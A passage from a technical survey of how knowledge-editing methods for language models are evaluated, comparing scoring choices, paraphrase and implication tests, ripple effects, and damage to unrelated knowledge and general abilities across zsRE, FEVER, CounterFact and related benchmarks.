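Unlike single edits, these edits accumulated in one model, so they may have interfered with each other. Every editor again scored highest under teacher forcing. The drop from teacher forcing to a judge ranged from 12 points for AlphaEdit to 35 for RLEdit, so no fixed correction would turn an old zsRE score into a realistic one. AlphaEdit scored higher under the judge than under exact match, perhaps because the judge accepts other wordings, while RLEdit scored lower.

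Gu and colleagues also made the edited models choose between the old and the new answer. RLEdit's model had written the exact target for 72.5% of the questions, but it chose the new answer only 41.9% of the time. The unedited model chose it 33.7% of the time, and AlphaEdit's model 79.4%. They conclude that many edits change what a model writes without replacing what it has stored. The test may be stricter than ordinary use, because listing the old answer as an option could itself make the model more likely to choose it.

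Pohl and colleagues found a smaller loss from free generation. They applied 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with MEMIT, LoRA and two methods that put facts into the prompt. On zsRE with GPT-J, MEMIT scored 72.7% when answers were checked token by token and 62.9% when 20 generated tokens were searched for the answer. The other three methods lost between 10 and 12 points. One likely reason the loss was smaller is that a text search ignores everything around the match, so an answer still counts as correct if the model keeps writing after it.

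A text search has the opposite problem of marking wrong answers correct. Given the opening "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", an edited model described the Italian politician's years in parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome. The expected answer was "Rome", so the search counted this as a success. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 answers by hand and found that such false matches became more common as the text got longer, while missed correct answers were fairly rare. On zsRE, the length hardly mattered, because a model that did not give the answer within the first few tokens almost never gave it later.

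The choice of score also changed which editor ranked first. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT was the best of the four editors when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one, and the worst under token-by-token marking. Pohl and colleagues therefore propose that researchers show how such choices affect results, and they released software for doing so. The software combines four editing datasets in one framework, applies each scoring method wherever the data allow, and runs general language tests on the same edited models.

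### Several tests called zsRE

A zsRE score also depends on the version of the dataset. In the version that De Cao's and Mitchell's teams both used, the targets were BART's lower-ranked answers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* tests MEMIT on 10,000 real-world facts with the correct answers as targets, with the stated aim of testing whether an editor can add correct information. Yang and colleagues also use 10,000 items but describe them as counterfactual.

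The two descriptions may refer to the same items. According to Gu and colleagues, each zsRE example has both a correct answer and a plausible false one, so a team could use either as the target and still call the test zsRE. If a paper gives only the dataset's name, readers can't tell whether its edits targeted the correct answers or the false ones.

Even the origin of the data has become unclear. Gu and colleagues mistakenly say that zsRE derives from Natural Questions, which appeared in 2019, two years after zsRE. They probably say this because later versions of zsRE take their unrelated questions from Natural Questions. *Editing Large Language Models* used such a version, and it cites De Cao's, Mitchell's and the ROME team's papers together for its data split. One of its tables also uses the zsRE label for both a T5 model already fine-tuned on Natural Questions and a GPT-J model without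 such training.

MEND's reported edit success on GPT-J varies widely across papers that use zsRE. It is 98.47% in the 2025 paper on information-theoretic editing and 45.60% in *Editing Large Language Models*. It is 19.4% in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, where MEND had to make 10,000 edits at once. The number of edits, how the editor was trained, the choice of target and how answers are marked can all contribute to such gaps, and the label "zsRE" specifies none of them.

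### Why FEVER faded and zsRE stayed

In 2023, *Editing Large Language Models* named only zsRE and CounterFact as the datasets in common use. Pohl and colleagues list four established datasets for 2025, not including FEVER. A few studies still use FEVER, such as Chen and colleagues' 2024 tests of EREN and *More Edits, More Stable* in 2026.

FEVER requires a classifier, and it also fits poorly with the design of newer editors. ROME and MEMIT treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and change the weights so that the model produces a new object when given the subject and relation. A zsRE question supplies the subject and relation, and its answer is the object. A FEVER claim already contains its object, so the edit has to change a verdict on the whole sentence. A researcher could treat "false" as the object, but the edit would then link the subject to a verdict without teaching the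 model anything about the subject.

Marking became harder with the move from FEVER to zsRE. Two of the three components of the usual score, teacher forcing and partial credit, would do no harm on FEVER, because a one-token verdict has no earlier tokens to supply and cannot be partly right. The third, truncation, could still hide an error if the model writes its verdict as text.

### Scoring in 2026

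Editing papers from 2026 mark answers in different ways. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) defines success on zsRE as the share of questions for which the model's most probable answer is the target. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, March 2026) uses the same formula. Read literally, the formula requires the whole answer to match, but it does not specify whether the model generates the answer freely or is given the correct preceding tokens as it predicts each one.

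The results suggest that teacher forcing was used, at least in the second case. Liu and colleagues report that AlphaEdit on LLaMA3 reached 94.27% edit success on zsRE and 32.65% on unrelated questions. Gu and colleagues report 96.16% and 33.03% with teacher forcing, and 78.00% and 12.40% without it. The two teams used different numbers of edits and possibly different versions of the model, so the match is only weak evidence. However, Gu and colleagues describe teacher forcing as widely adopted in the field.

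Other teams have changed their marking. *EtCon* (2025) follows the design of Yang and colleagues, in which the model reasons step by step and writes until it stops on its own, and a stronger model marks the complete answer correct or incorrect. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) replaced the single mark with two scores from 0 to 5 and told the judge to choose the lower score when unsure. One of its examples of a zero is an edited model that began with the new fact, then took it back and answered from its original knowledge. That edit would have counted as a success if the marking had covered only the text up to the new fact.

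## Whether an edit carries over to rewordings and implications

The third premise is that an edit works beyond the exact sentence the editor received. Suppose a maintainer changes a model's answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" One user may word the question differently. Another may ask something that depends on the new fact, such as who the prime minister is married to. A third may want an article on British politics, where the model has to use the new fact without being asked about it. Of these three cases, FEVER and zsRE test only the rewording.

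### What paraphrase accuracy caught

On FEVER, first-layer fine-tuning always changed the verdict on the edited claim and rarely changed the verdicts on other claims, but paraphrases of the edited claim usually kept the old verdict. A test without paraphrases would have missed this failure. De Cao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overfits to the specific input. The stopping rule may also contribute, because when the edited claim crosses the 0.5 threshold, a paraphrase that started further from it can still be on the old side.

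The table gives paraphrase accuracy in percent, with zsRE split by who wrote the rewordings.

| Editor | FEVER, machine-made | zsRE, machine-made | zsRE, human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 42.24 | 89.86 | 93.59 |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 95.58 | 97.77 | 98.84 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 82.69 | 86.50 | 92.06 |
| KnowledgeEditor trained on paraphrases | 95.25 | 91.20 | 94.53 |
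| KnowledgeEditor with a weight limit instead of the KL constraint | 99.01 | 97.16 | 99.24 |

The bottom row shows why this measure can mislead on its own. The weight-limited editor changed more than half of the model's other answers on both datasets. An edit that pushes most claims towards the new verdict will also change the verdicts on rewordings. Fine-tuning all layers has the same problem to a lesser degree.

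### The quality of the rewordings

On zsRE, De Cao and colleagues compared editors' scores on back-translated rewordings with their scores on human-written ones. To their surprise, every editor scored higher on the human-written ones, KnowledgeEditor by more than five points. They speculate that some back-translated rewordings change the original meaning or aren't fluent. Chen and colleagues later found faulty rewordings in the FEVER data, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the scores on back-translated rewordings somewhat understate how well edits carry over.

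Training KnowledgeEditor on machine-made paraphrases removed about a third of its failures on machine-made zsRE rewordings and nearly as large a share on human-written ones, so the editor had learned more than the quirks of the translation software that produced the paraphrases.

The human-written rewordings are an easier test than they appear, however. They come from the crowdworkers' templates, and since the 2021 training and validation data share relations, BART had probably trained on most of these wordings with other names filled in. Real users may word their questions differently, and even one added line of instruction lowered edit success in later tests.

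### How consistent the models were before any edit

An edit is unlikely to carry over to every rewording of a question if the base model already answered those rewordings differently. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase and colleagues found that BART-base gave the same answer to both wordings of a zsRE question for only 69.5% of pairs. The figure was 91.82% when its answer to the first wording was right and 61.39% when that answer was wrong. On their Wikidata questions, the overall figure was 25.8%.

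They then used SLAG, their learned editor, to correct wrong answers on zsRE. Agreement between wordings rose from 61.39% to 94.53%, although this version of SLAG had not trained on rewordings. On the Wikidata questions, it rose from 24.69% to 84.56%. They counted a rewording as consistent if the model gave it the same answer as the original question, even when that answer was not the edit target. This makes little difference on zsRE, where about 94% of edits succeeded. Corrected zsRE answers were thus about as stable across wordings as the answers the model originally got right. This is probably the best evidence for the third premise where rewordings are concerned.

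De Cao and colleagues kept only rewordings that the base model already answered the same way as the original. With consistency near 70%, such a filter would discard roughly three in ten good rewordings, which would inflate scores if edits carried over badly to the discarded ones. On zsRE, Hase and colleagues found that consistency rose after an edit whether or not the model had been consistent before, so the filter probably had little effect on the zsRE scores. Earlier consistency mattered more on the Wikidata questions, where agreement after the edit was 90.1% if the model had been fully consistent and 77.1% if it had been fully inconsistent. Nobody has made the same comparison for FEVER's claims, which have no human-written rewordings.

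### The same question as multiple choice

A user can also ask a question in another form. Gu and colleagues tested this on zsRE in an April 2026 study. They were studying what they call surface compliance, in which an edited model writes the new answer but picks the old one when it has to choose.

The test used 1,000 questions, selected to be ones on which the unedited model, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, had a settled answer. The model answered each candidate question, wrote a supporting passage from memory, then answered again with the passage in its prompt. Only questions that got the same answer both times were kept. After the edits, the model had to choose between its old answer and the new one for each question. In a second version, it could also choose "uncertain".

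In the two-option version, the model edited with UltraEdit chose the new answer for 37.3% of questions, although it had written the exact target for 58.5%. If both scores cover the same questions, at least 21% of the edits were surface compliance. For RLEdit, the minimum is 31%, based on the scores given earlier. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer about as often as it wrote it, so surface compliance doesn't affect all editors equally.

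Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit score below the unedited model, but their table of percentages shows both slightly above it. In a separate check, the order of the options made little difference (40.7% against 38.4%), but the study reports that check only for the unedited model.

They also gave the models short passages to read before choosing. With a passage supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4%. The unedited model follows passages too, choosing the new answer 88.5% of the time when a passage supported it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the edit was shallow. But it is a practical problem for a system that retrieves documents, since one outdated page could undo a correction.

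Finally, they overwrote the 1,000 corrections with false answers and then made the corrections again. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the correct answer 56.8% of the time after the second correction, down from 79.4% after the first.

### Why neither dataset tests consequences

Mitchell and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that existing editing datasets did not test what follows from an edit. In their example, after an edit makes Boris Johnson the answer to "Who is the UK PM?", the model should answer "no" when asked whether he is a private citizen. Back-translation cannot turn the first question into the second, because it aims to keep the meaning the same.

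A reworded question is still about the United Kingdom, and its correct answer is still the edit target, which the editor was given. The question about private citizens is about Johnson, and its answer appears nowhere in the edit, so the model has to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge that a prime minister holds public office. An editor that only links certain words to a certain answer can score 100% on rewordings and still get the question about private citizens wrong.

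zsRE's templates have the same limit, since all the templates for a relation ask for the same fact. FEVER probably contains some claims that follow from others, but its annotators did not record which ones, so a researcher can't pick them out.

### Entailed claims

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits carry over to implications using LeapOfThought, a dataset that pairs a fact with a claim whose truth depends on it. For example, it pairs the fact that a viper is a vertebrate with the claim that a viper has a brain. They took a RoBERTa-base classifier that wrongly labeled some of the facts as false, edited it to correct those errors, and checked how it then labeled the dependent claims.

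Before the edits, the classifier correctly judged 58.3% of the claims that follow from the edited facts. Guessing would give about 50%, since half the claims in the dataset are true. After the edits, it judged 72% to 76% correctly, depending on the editor, but the differences between editors were too small to be meaningful. The edits carried over to some consequences, but about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong, even though almost every edit had succeeded on the fact itself. Adding entailed claims to the editor's training did not help.

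The classifier judged 85.6% of dependent claims correctly when it had accepted the underlying fact from the start, a higher rate than for edited facts. The comparison is rough, because the classifier had rejected few facts and may have contained less information about their subjects. Some items are also nonsense, such as "A sunlight is a good health." Even before editing, the classifier was often inconsistent. When it misjudged a dependent claim, it should also have rejected the underlying fact, but it did so only 16.5% of the time.

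### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test called RippleEdits. It contains 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata and 2,000 false edits, half of them about popular subjects. Each edit has around 19 to 27 test questions. The team counted only edits that had succeeded and questions for which the model had shown the necessary knowledge beforehand, so a low score can't come from a failed edit or missing knowledge.

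The questions fall under six criteria. Two check that other facts about the subject stay the same. A third uses another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince, so it tests rewording. The other three test consequences of the edit. The table illustrates these three with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, and shows accuracy in percent on GPT-2 XL.

| Consequence | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
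|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rule | Who is the new sibling's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Same fact through another subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |

Across the models, the three editors averaged between 38% and 66% over all six criteria. Even these averages overstate the editors' performance, because they include accuracy on alternative names, which was at least 86.8% in every case.

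Edits about popular subjects carried over less often to facts that follow from them by logical rules. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on these implied facts was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts that need to change.

In samples of 200 ROME failures per model, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of cases. The other outputs were non-answers, such as "a mystery", or text that was wrong or unrelated.

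Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better than editing the weights. On randomly chosen facts, LLaMA with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.7% after an edit with ROME and 82.5% when the prompt began with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact. The model could evidently work out many consequences of a fact given in the prompt, so weak reasoning can't account for all the failures after weight edits.

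### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that require a chain of two to four facts. Its leading example is "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" To answer it, an unedited model from Boris Johnson's time in office needs the facts that Johnson is Prime Minister and that his wife is Carrie Johnson. If an edit replaces Johnson with Rishi Sunak in the first fact, the right answer becomes Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty. The question mentions neither politician, so the model has to combine the edit with what it had already learned about Sunak's marriage.

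The team used only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact, asked each question in three phrasings, and counted the item as correct if any answer was right. The table shows the results in percent for the main dataset, whose edits state false facts.

| Editor on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Chain question answered | Answered when writing out the steps |
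|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT's 7.0% should be compared with the unedited model's 40.5%, because that model also failed most chain questions even though it could recall every fact. If edited facts were as usable as original ones, MEMIT's model should have answered about 37% of the questions (91.3% of 40.5%), but it answered less than a fifth of that.

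Part of this gap may have a different cause. Training text often states directly who a prime minister's wife is, so the unedited model may answer some questions without combining facts. No such text exists for a false edit. Letting the model write out its steps more than doubled ROME's score but did not improve the unedited model's. This suggests that an edited fact is especially hard to use when the model has to recall it without writing out its steps.

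Zhong and colleagues' method, MeLLo, does not change the model's weights. It stores the edits as text, has the model split a question into smaller ones, and checks each intermediate answer against the stored edits. They report that it did far better than the methods that edit weights.

Later papers agree that editing methods struggle most with the consequences of an edit, but they differ on which kind is hardest. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that models do worst on two-step questions and that performance falls as the number of steps grows. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical rules the most challenging category. The RippleEdits scores suggest that the hardest kind depends on the editor, since MEND did best on logical rules while ROME and MEMIT did worst on them. Researchers still use MQuAKE to test GPT-J. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses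 599 two-step questions and separates those in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second.

### Longer text

All these tests use short answers. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) applied edits from zsRE and CounterFact to models and had the edited models write short articles. For each edit, the model wrote one article about the edited subject and another about something closely related. If the edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, the second article was about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where the tower stands. The prompts also listed details to include, such as the city and the architect.

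The team sampled 100 items from each dataset and edited each zsRE item twice, once from a true answer to a false one and once the reverse. A trained classifier rated the articles from 1 to 7. On Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME and MEMIT both raised the rating for agreement with the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 in articles about the subject. In the related articles, the rating rose only from 2.0 to 3.5 with ROME and 3.3 with MEMIT.

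Both editors also made the articles less accurate about other things. The rating for agreement with facts that were true before the edit fell from 3.5 to 1.9 with ROME and 2.0 with MEMIT. Rosati and colleagues call this factual drift. In one article, after an edit to the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard, the model described a Russian cosplayer of the same name, born in the 1980s. In another, it attributed the iPod to Nintendo in one sentence and to Apple in the next.

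The usual short-answer scores barely correlated with agreement with the edit (0.10 to 0.17) or with factual consistency (−0.08 to 0.05). The ratings are noisy, which would lower any correlation. The team checked the classifier against students' ratings of only 12 edits, all from CounterFact, and the students' agreement was 0.348, where 1 is perfect. The exact correlations therefore deserve little weight, particularly for zsRE, but the examples of articles that contradict themselves don't depend on the ratings.

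### Which consequences should follow

These tests all assume that we can know what should follow from an edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) challenges this assumption. It notes that editing researchers have treated their task as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. The revised beliefs must be logically consistent, but there is usually more than one way to make them so. One of the paper's twelve open problems is that people want to be able to make any edit, but some edits have many unknown consequences. Another is that many claims in editing datasets are imprecise, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", so it is unclear what they imply.

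In explaining their criteria for RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues write that giving Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is. But one of their rules for generating test questions is based on siblings sharing a mother, and under it Prince would get the new sibling's mother. Either outcome could be reasonable, and the edit doesn't determine which is right.

MQuAKE's false edits raise similar doubts. One makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, and the expected answer depends on Watt still working for the University of Glasgow. A sensible reader might instead conclude that this James Watt worked for Pixar. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that factual drift is open to the same objection, because some edits ought to change other facts, as when moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome means it is no longer in France.

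A low score on false edits may therefore partly reflect defensible answers. This objection is much weaker for real updates. When Sunak became prime minister, his marriage did not change, so there was no dispute about who the prime minister's wife was. Yet on the recent, true facts in RippleEdits, models whose weights had been edited correctly answered 23.7% to 54.3% of questions about the new answer, depending on the editor and model. An article that credits the iPod to both Nintendo and Apple is also wrong, however the disputed cases are resolved.

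## Whether unrelated knowledge stays intact

The fourth premise is that any important damage would show up on the inputs used to check for side effects. In the 2021 tests, the best editors left about 98% of other predictions unchanged or barely reduced accuracy. How reassuring these figures are depends on what the score measures and which inputs the researchers chose.

### What each measure counts

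Researchers have measured side effects in three ways. Retain accuracy counts unchanged predictions, KL divergence measures how far the probabilities move, and drawdown measures lost accuracy. The three can disagree about the same edit, as in this invented example with four FEVER claims:

| Claim | Label | Probability of "true" before | Probability after | Effect on verdict | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
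| A | True | 0.60 | 0.45 | Right to wrong | 0.05 |
| B | False | 0.55 | 0.40 | Wrong to right | 0.05 |
| C | True | 0.95 | 0.55 | Stays right | 0.41 |
| D | True | 0.95 | 0.95 | Stays right | 0 |

The model gets three of the four claims right before the edit and three right after it, so drawdown is zero. But two of the four verdicts changed, so retain accuracy is 50%. Most of the KL divergence comes from claim C, whose verdict stayed the same. So neither drawdown nor KL divergence shows how many predictions changed.

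The gap between changed answers and lost accuracy can be much wider in question answering, where a wrong answer can also change to another wrong answer. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, a tuned version of fine-tuning changed about a quarter of the other zsRE answers but lowered accuracy by only 0.43 percentage points. On the test set of roughly 15,000 questions, one edit at these rates would change about 3,800 answers but reduce the number of correct ones by only about 65.

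Hase and colleagues found that edits change wrong answers more often than correct ones. On zsRE, about 96% of correct answers stayed the same after an edit, compared with about 75% of wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers that changed became other wrong answers. Drawdown misses these changes because it measures only the loss in accuracy.

Later researchers kept using accuracy to measure locality. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) criticizes previous work for measuring locality as the change in accuracy on a dataset where accuracy was below 30%. It instead compares the model's answers before and after the edit.

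In their 2021 paper on MEND, Mitchell and colleagues define a local edit as one with a small KL divergence on unrelated inputs, but the measure they report is drawdown, the drop in accuracy on those inputs. For zsRE, they estimated the divergence during training only along the tokens of the dataset's answer, because covering every possible answer would have taken too long. BART would often have written a different answer, so the estimate is based partly on text the model would not produce. They defend the shortcut by pointing to MEND's low drawdown, but drawdown could be low even if many wrong answers had changed.

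### How many claims one edit changes

In Hase and colleagues' test, correcting one FEVER verdict by fine-tuning with tuned settings left 98.80% of the other verdicts unchanged. The test set has 10,444 claims, so a typical edit would change about 125 other verdicts. Accuracy rose by 0.22 percentage points, a net gain of about 23 correct verdicts. Each changed verdict becomes either right or wrong, so a typical edit would have corrected about 74 other verdicts and spoiled about 51. These counts are estimates because the team measured retention on random samples.

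The team suspects that accuracy rose slightly because the training and test data have different mixes of true and false claims. On development data with the same mix as the training data, the same method lowered accuracy by 0.18 points, so the small gain does not mean that editing improves the classifier in general.

The team also flipped each of the 10,444 verdicts in turn, starting from the original model each time, and recorded which other verdicts changed. They call the result a belief graph, in which each claim is a point and an arrow runs from one claim to another if editing the first changes the verdict on the second. The graph has 1.88 million arrows, or about 180 per edit. This is more than the estimate of 125, possibly because the graph includes edits to verdicts that were already right, and confident verdicts may need larger weight changes.

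Edits differed widely in how many other verdicts they changed. The top 5% each changed more than 390, and 5% of edits turned at least 211 correct verdicts into wrong ones. Some claims were also very easy to disturb, with one in twenty changing its verdict in response to more than 1,088 different edits, about a tenth of the total.

These changes did not seem to follow from the meaning of the claims, as the consequences of a good edit should. When the team inspected parts of the graph, they saw no reason why some claims were connected and others were not. The connections were also inconsistent. When editing claim A changed claim B and editing B changed claim C, editing A changed C only 66.64% of the time.

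Uncertainty probably explains part of this pattern. De Cao and colleagues plotted BERT's scores before and after edits with KnowledgeEditor, and the wrongly flipped verdicts were mostly ones the model had been unsure about. A small shift is enough to flip such a verdict, whatever the edit is about. Consistent with this, Hase and colleagues found that wrong FEVER verdicts changed more often than right ones, at about 4% against 2.5%. Both rates are higher than the overall rates the team reports elsewhere, so only the direction of the difference is reliable.

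### What random questions leave out

The 2021 tests drew comparison questions at random from the dataset, and such questions rarely resemble the edit. zsRE covers 120 relations, so if these were equally common, only about one random question in 120 would ask for the same relation as the edit. If an edit that places one mountain in South America made the model place every mountain there, the model could still keep more than 99% of its answers to the comparison questions.

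Mitchell and colleagues give milder examples of this failure, which they call overgeneralization. They used MEND to change a small T5 model's answer for the president of Mexico from Enrique Peña Nieto to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. The edited model also answered López Obrador when asked for the vice president. It had given a different wrong name before the edit, so this mistake would not have added to drawdown.

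In a larger T5 model, an edit corrected the maker of the Astra car from Mahindra to Opel. The model still gave the right makers for the Mustang, the Model S and the Wrangler, but it now attributed the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf to Opel. After the edit that credited Michael Jackson with *Thriller*, the model also credited him with *Back in Black*, which it had correctly attributed to AC/DC before. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often MEND makes such mistakes.

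Hase and colleagues also used Wikidata5m to test pairs of questions about the same person, such as which award the chemist Mary Good received and which university she attended. Changing the first answer should not normally affect the second. The table shows the percentage of other answers that stayed the same after an edit.

| Editor | Another fact about the same person | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
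| Tuned fine-tuning | 41.46 | 58.62 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 40.84 | 53.58 |
| SLAG | 47.85 | 63.51 |

Every editor changed answers about the person in the edited fact more often than answers to random questions, by 13 to 17 percentage points. Even the best editor changed more than half of the paired answers. Scores on random questions are low partly because the base model is weak and its wrong answers change easily, so the gap between the columns is more informative than either column alone.

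Training can close part of the gap. An editor trained only to protect random questions isn't specifically trained to protect similar ones. Adding same-person pairs to SLAG's training objective raised the share of these answers that stayed the same by 9.71 points, although fewer edits succeeded.

### Why a lookup cache could pass

The lookup cache described earlier scored about as well as MEND on FEVER and zsRE. It could do this without interpreting the questions, because it only needed rewordings to fall within a fixed distance of the stored edit and random inputs to fall outside it. A question about Mexico's vice president is much closer than a random input to one about its president, so the cache could easily return the same name for both.

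The random inputs can still reveal an editor that disturbs everything, as they did with the weight-limited version of KnowledgeEditor, but they cannot show that an editor has distinguished the edited fact from similar ones.

### SERAC and questions that nearly match

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced both a harder test and an editor designed for it. The editor, SERAC, leaves the base model's weights alone and has three parts:

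- **An edit memory** stores each edit as text.
- **A scope classifier** estimates the probability that a new input is affected by each stored edit.
- **A counterfactual model**, a separate small model, reads the most relevant edit together with the new input and writes the answer.

If z* is the stored edit with the highest probability β of being relevant to an input x, SERAC's answer is

f(x) = base model's answer to x, if β < 0.5;
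f(x) = counterfactual model's answer to x given z*, if β ≥ 0.5.

An input that the classifier judges unrelated gets the same answer as before the edit, so side effects can only come from classification errors. These errors can be serious because the counterfactual model contains little knowledge beyond the edit it is given. It answered only 4.2% of near-miss questions correctly.

QA-hard is a harder version of the usual zsRE test. It replaces the random comparison questions with training questions whose sentence embeddings (vectors representing their meaning) are very similar to the edit's. In one example, the edit is about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, and the comparison question is about the class of USS Sumner. QA-hard also adds harder questions that the edit should affect, such as true-or-false versions and simple implications.

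The table gives percentages for ten simultaneous edits to a T5 model with 770 million parameters. The paper uses "drawdown" to mean the share of changed predictions, which is the opposite of retain accuracy and is not comparable with the drawdown in the MEND paper.

| Editor | zsRE: edit success | zsRE: other answers changed | QA-hard: edit success | QA-hard: other answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
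| Fine-tuning | 57.2 | 5.4 | 32.1 | 10.9 |
| Lookup cache | 94.4 | 5.1 | 51.5 | 13.2 |
| MEND | 82.3 | 18.7 | 47.8 | 25.5 |
| SERAC | 98.6 | 0.9 | 91.3 | 2.8 |

Every editor changed more answers on the near misses than on the random questions. The cache changed more than twice as many, as expected of a method that relies on distance. The cache still changed only about half as many answers as MEND, so MEND's training had not made it better than the cache at telling similar questions apart, at least with ten edits at once. The lower success rates on QA-hard come from the harder questions that the edit should affect, so they concern the third premise rather than this one.

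A second test used De Cao's FEVER classifier as its base model, with claims and evidence from VitaminC, a dataset built from Wikipedia revisions. Fine-tuning changed only 0.2% of the unrelated verdicts and MEND 2.1%, but both had edit success of about 60%, not far above chance. Few side effects are expected when an editor changes so little. SERAC had 87.7% edit success and changed 5.1% of the unrelated verdicts. Its scope classifier handled 99.3% of random claims correctly but only 70.6% of the near misses.

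Many of these near misses may differ only in a number. The team's example is two statements that put coronavirus deaths in the United States at 105,000 and 111,000. A classifier that turns each sentence into a vector separately and then compares the vectors may lose this difference. SERAC changed 24.7% of the unrelated verdicts with such a classifier and 7.4% with one of the same size that processed the edit and the claim together.

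Near misses are also harder to label. In one published example, the edit is that fewer than half of the AFC's 16 American football teams reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The supposedly unrelated claim is the same except that the period ends in 2017. Any team that reached the Super Bowl in the shorter period also reached it in the longer one, so the claim follows from the edit. An editor that correctly accepted the claim could lose credit for changing the model's verdict on it.

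### Locality scores on newer models

Random comparison questions are still common in tests on zsRE. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, applied 1,000 edits to several models and compared the zsRE score with two others. CounterFact's locality questions are about subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. If an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, they ask about other people whose mother tongue is French. The third score, text stability, compares the model's internal state before and after editing on prompts related to the original fact, where 100 means no change in direction. These are the results for LLaMA3 with 8 billion parameters:

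| Editor | zsRE locality | CounterFact locality | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 90.0 | 100 |
| AlphaEdit | 32.8 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| MEMIT | 32.9 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| ROME | 0.2 | 45.2 | 50.6 |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT appear to have done no harm on zsRE, where they scored slightly above the unedited model, but on CounterFact they lost 13 and 20 points. ROME's near-zero score confirms that random questions reveal a collapse.

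The comparison is limited because the zsRE and CounterFact scores come from separate sets of edits, and CounterFact's false targets may do more damage. Text stability is also hard to interpret, because a model's internal state can change without changing its answer. Still, other recent results suggest that neighbouring facts are difficult to protect. After 3,000 edits, the editor introduced in *KLOD* (2026) had the highest locality of the editing methods compared, but it scored only 44.75 on CounterFact with Llama3-8B and 29.45 with Qwen2.5-7B.

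### Damage to general abilities

Even well-chosen factual questions would not cover most of what people use a language model for. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) therefore distinguishes locality for other facts about the edited entity from locality for general abilities such as mathematical reasoning. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) took its edits from zsRE and tested the edited models on eight other tasks, including school mathematics and summarisation.

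A single edit can severely damage a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) found that some individual ROME edits from CounterFact pushed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, above 1,000 in all three tested models. The paper then tested the worst-affected version of each model on three standard tasks and found severe damage there too.

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) compared six editing methods on Llama2-7B and reported that each method affected different abilities about equally. MEND was one of the two methods that best preserved these abilities. If damage were always this uniform, a single test of general ability would be enough to detect it.

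Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, gives reasons to test general ability and to use more than a single score. After 1,000 edits, most of them from CounterFact, three of the five combinations of model and editor had fallen to about chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. For example, AlphaEdit lowered Qwen2.5-7B from 62.75% to 27.5%. Edit success was still 100% in all three cases, and locality on neighbouring subjects looked normal. Anand used the editors' published settings, but estimated the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit depend on from a fifth of the usual sample, which may have made these editors less stable.

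In another experiment, MMLU scores also failed to reflect the damage from editing. A cautious version of LoRA left Qwen's score unchanged at 62.75% after 1,000 edits. Anand also asked the model about unedited facts, providing three retrieved documents with each question: one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading. Accuracy on these questions fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% afterwards. With MEMIT, it fell to 45.4%, while the MMLU score dropped by only about two points.

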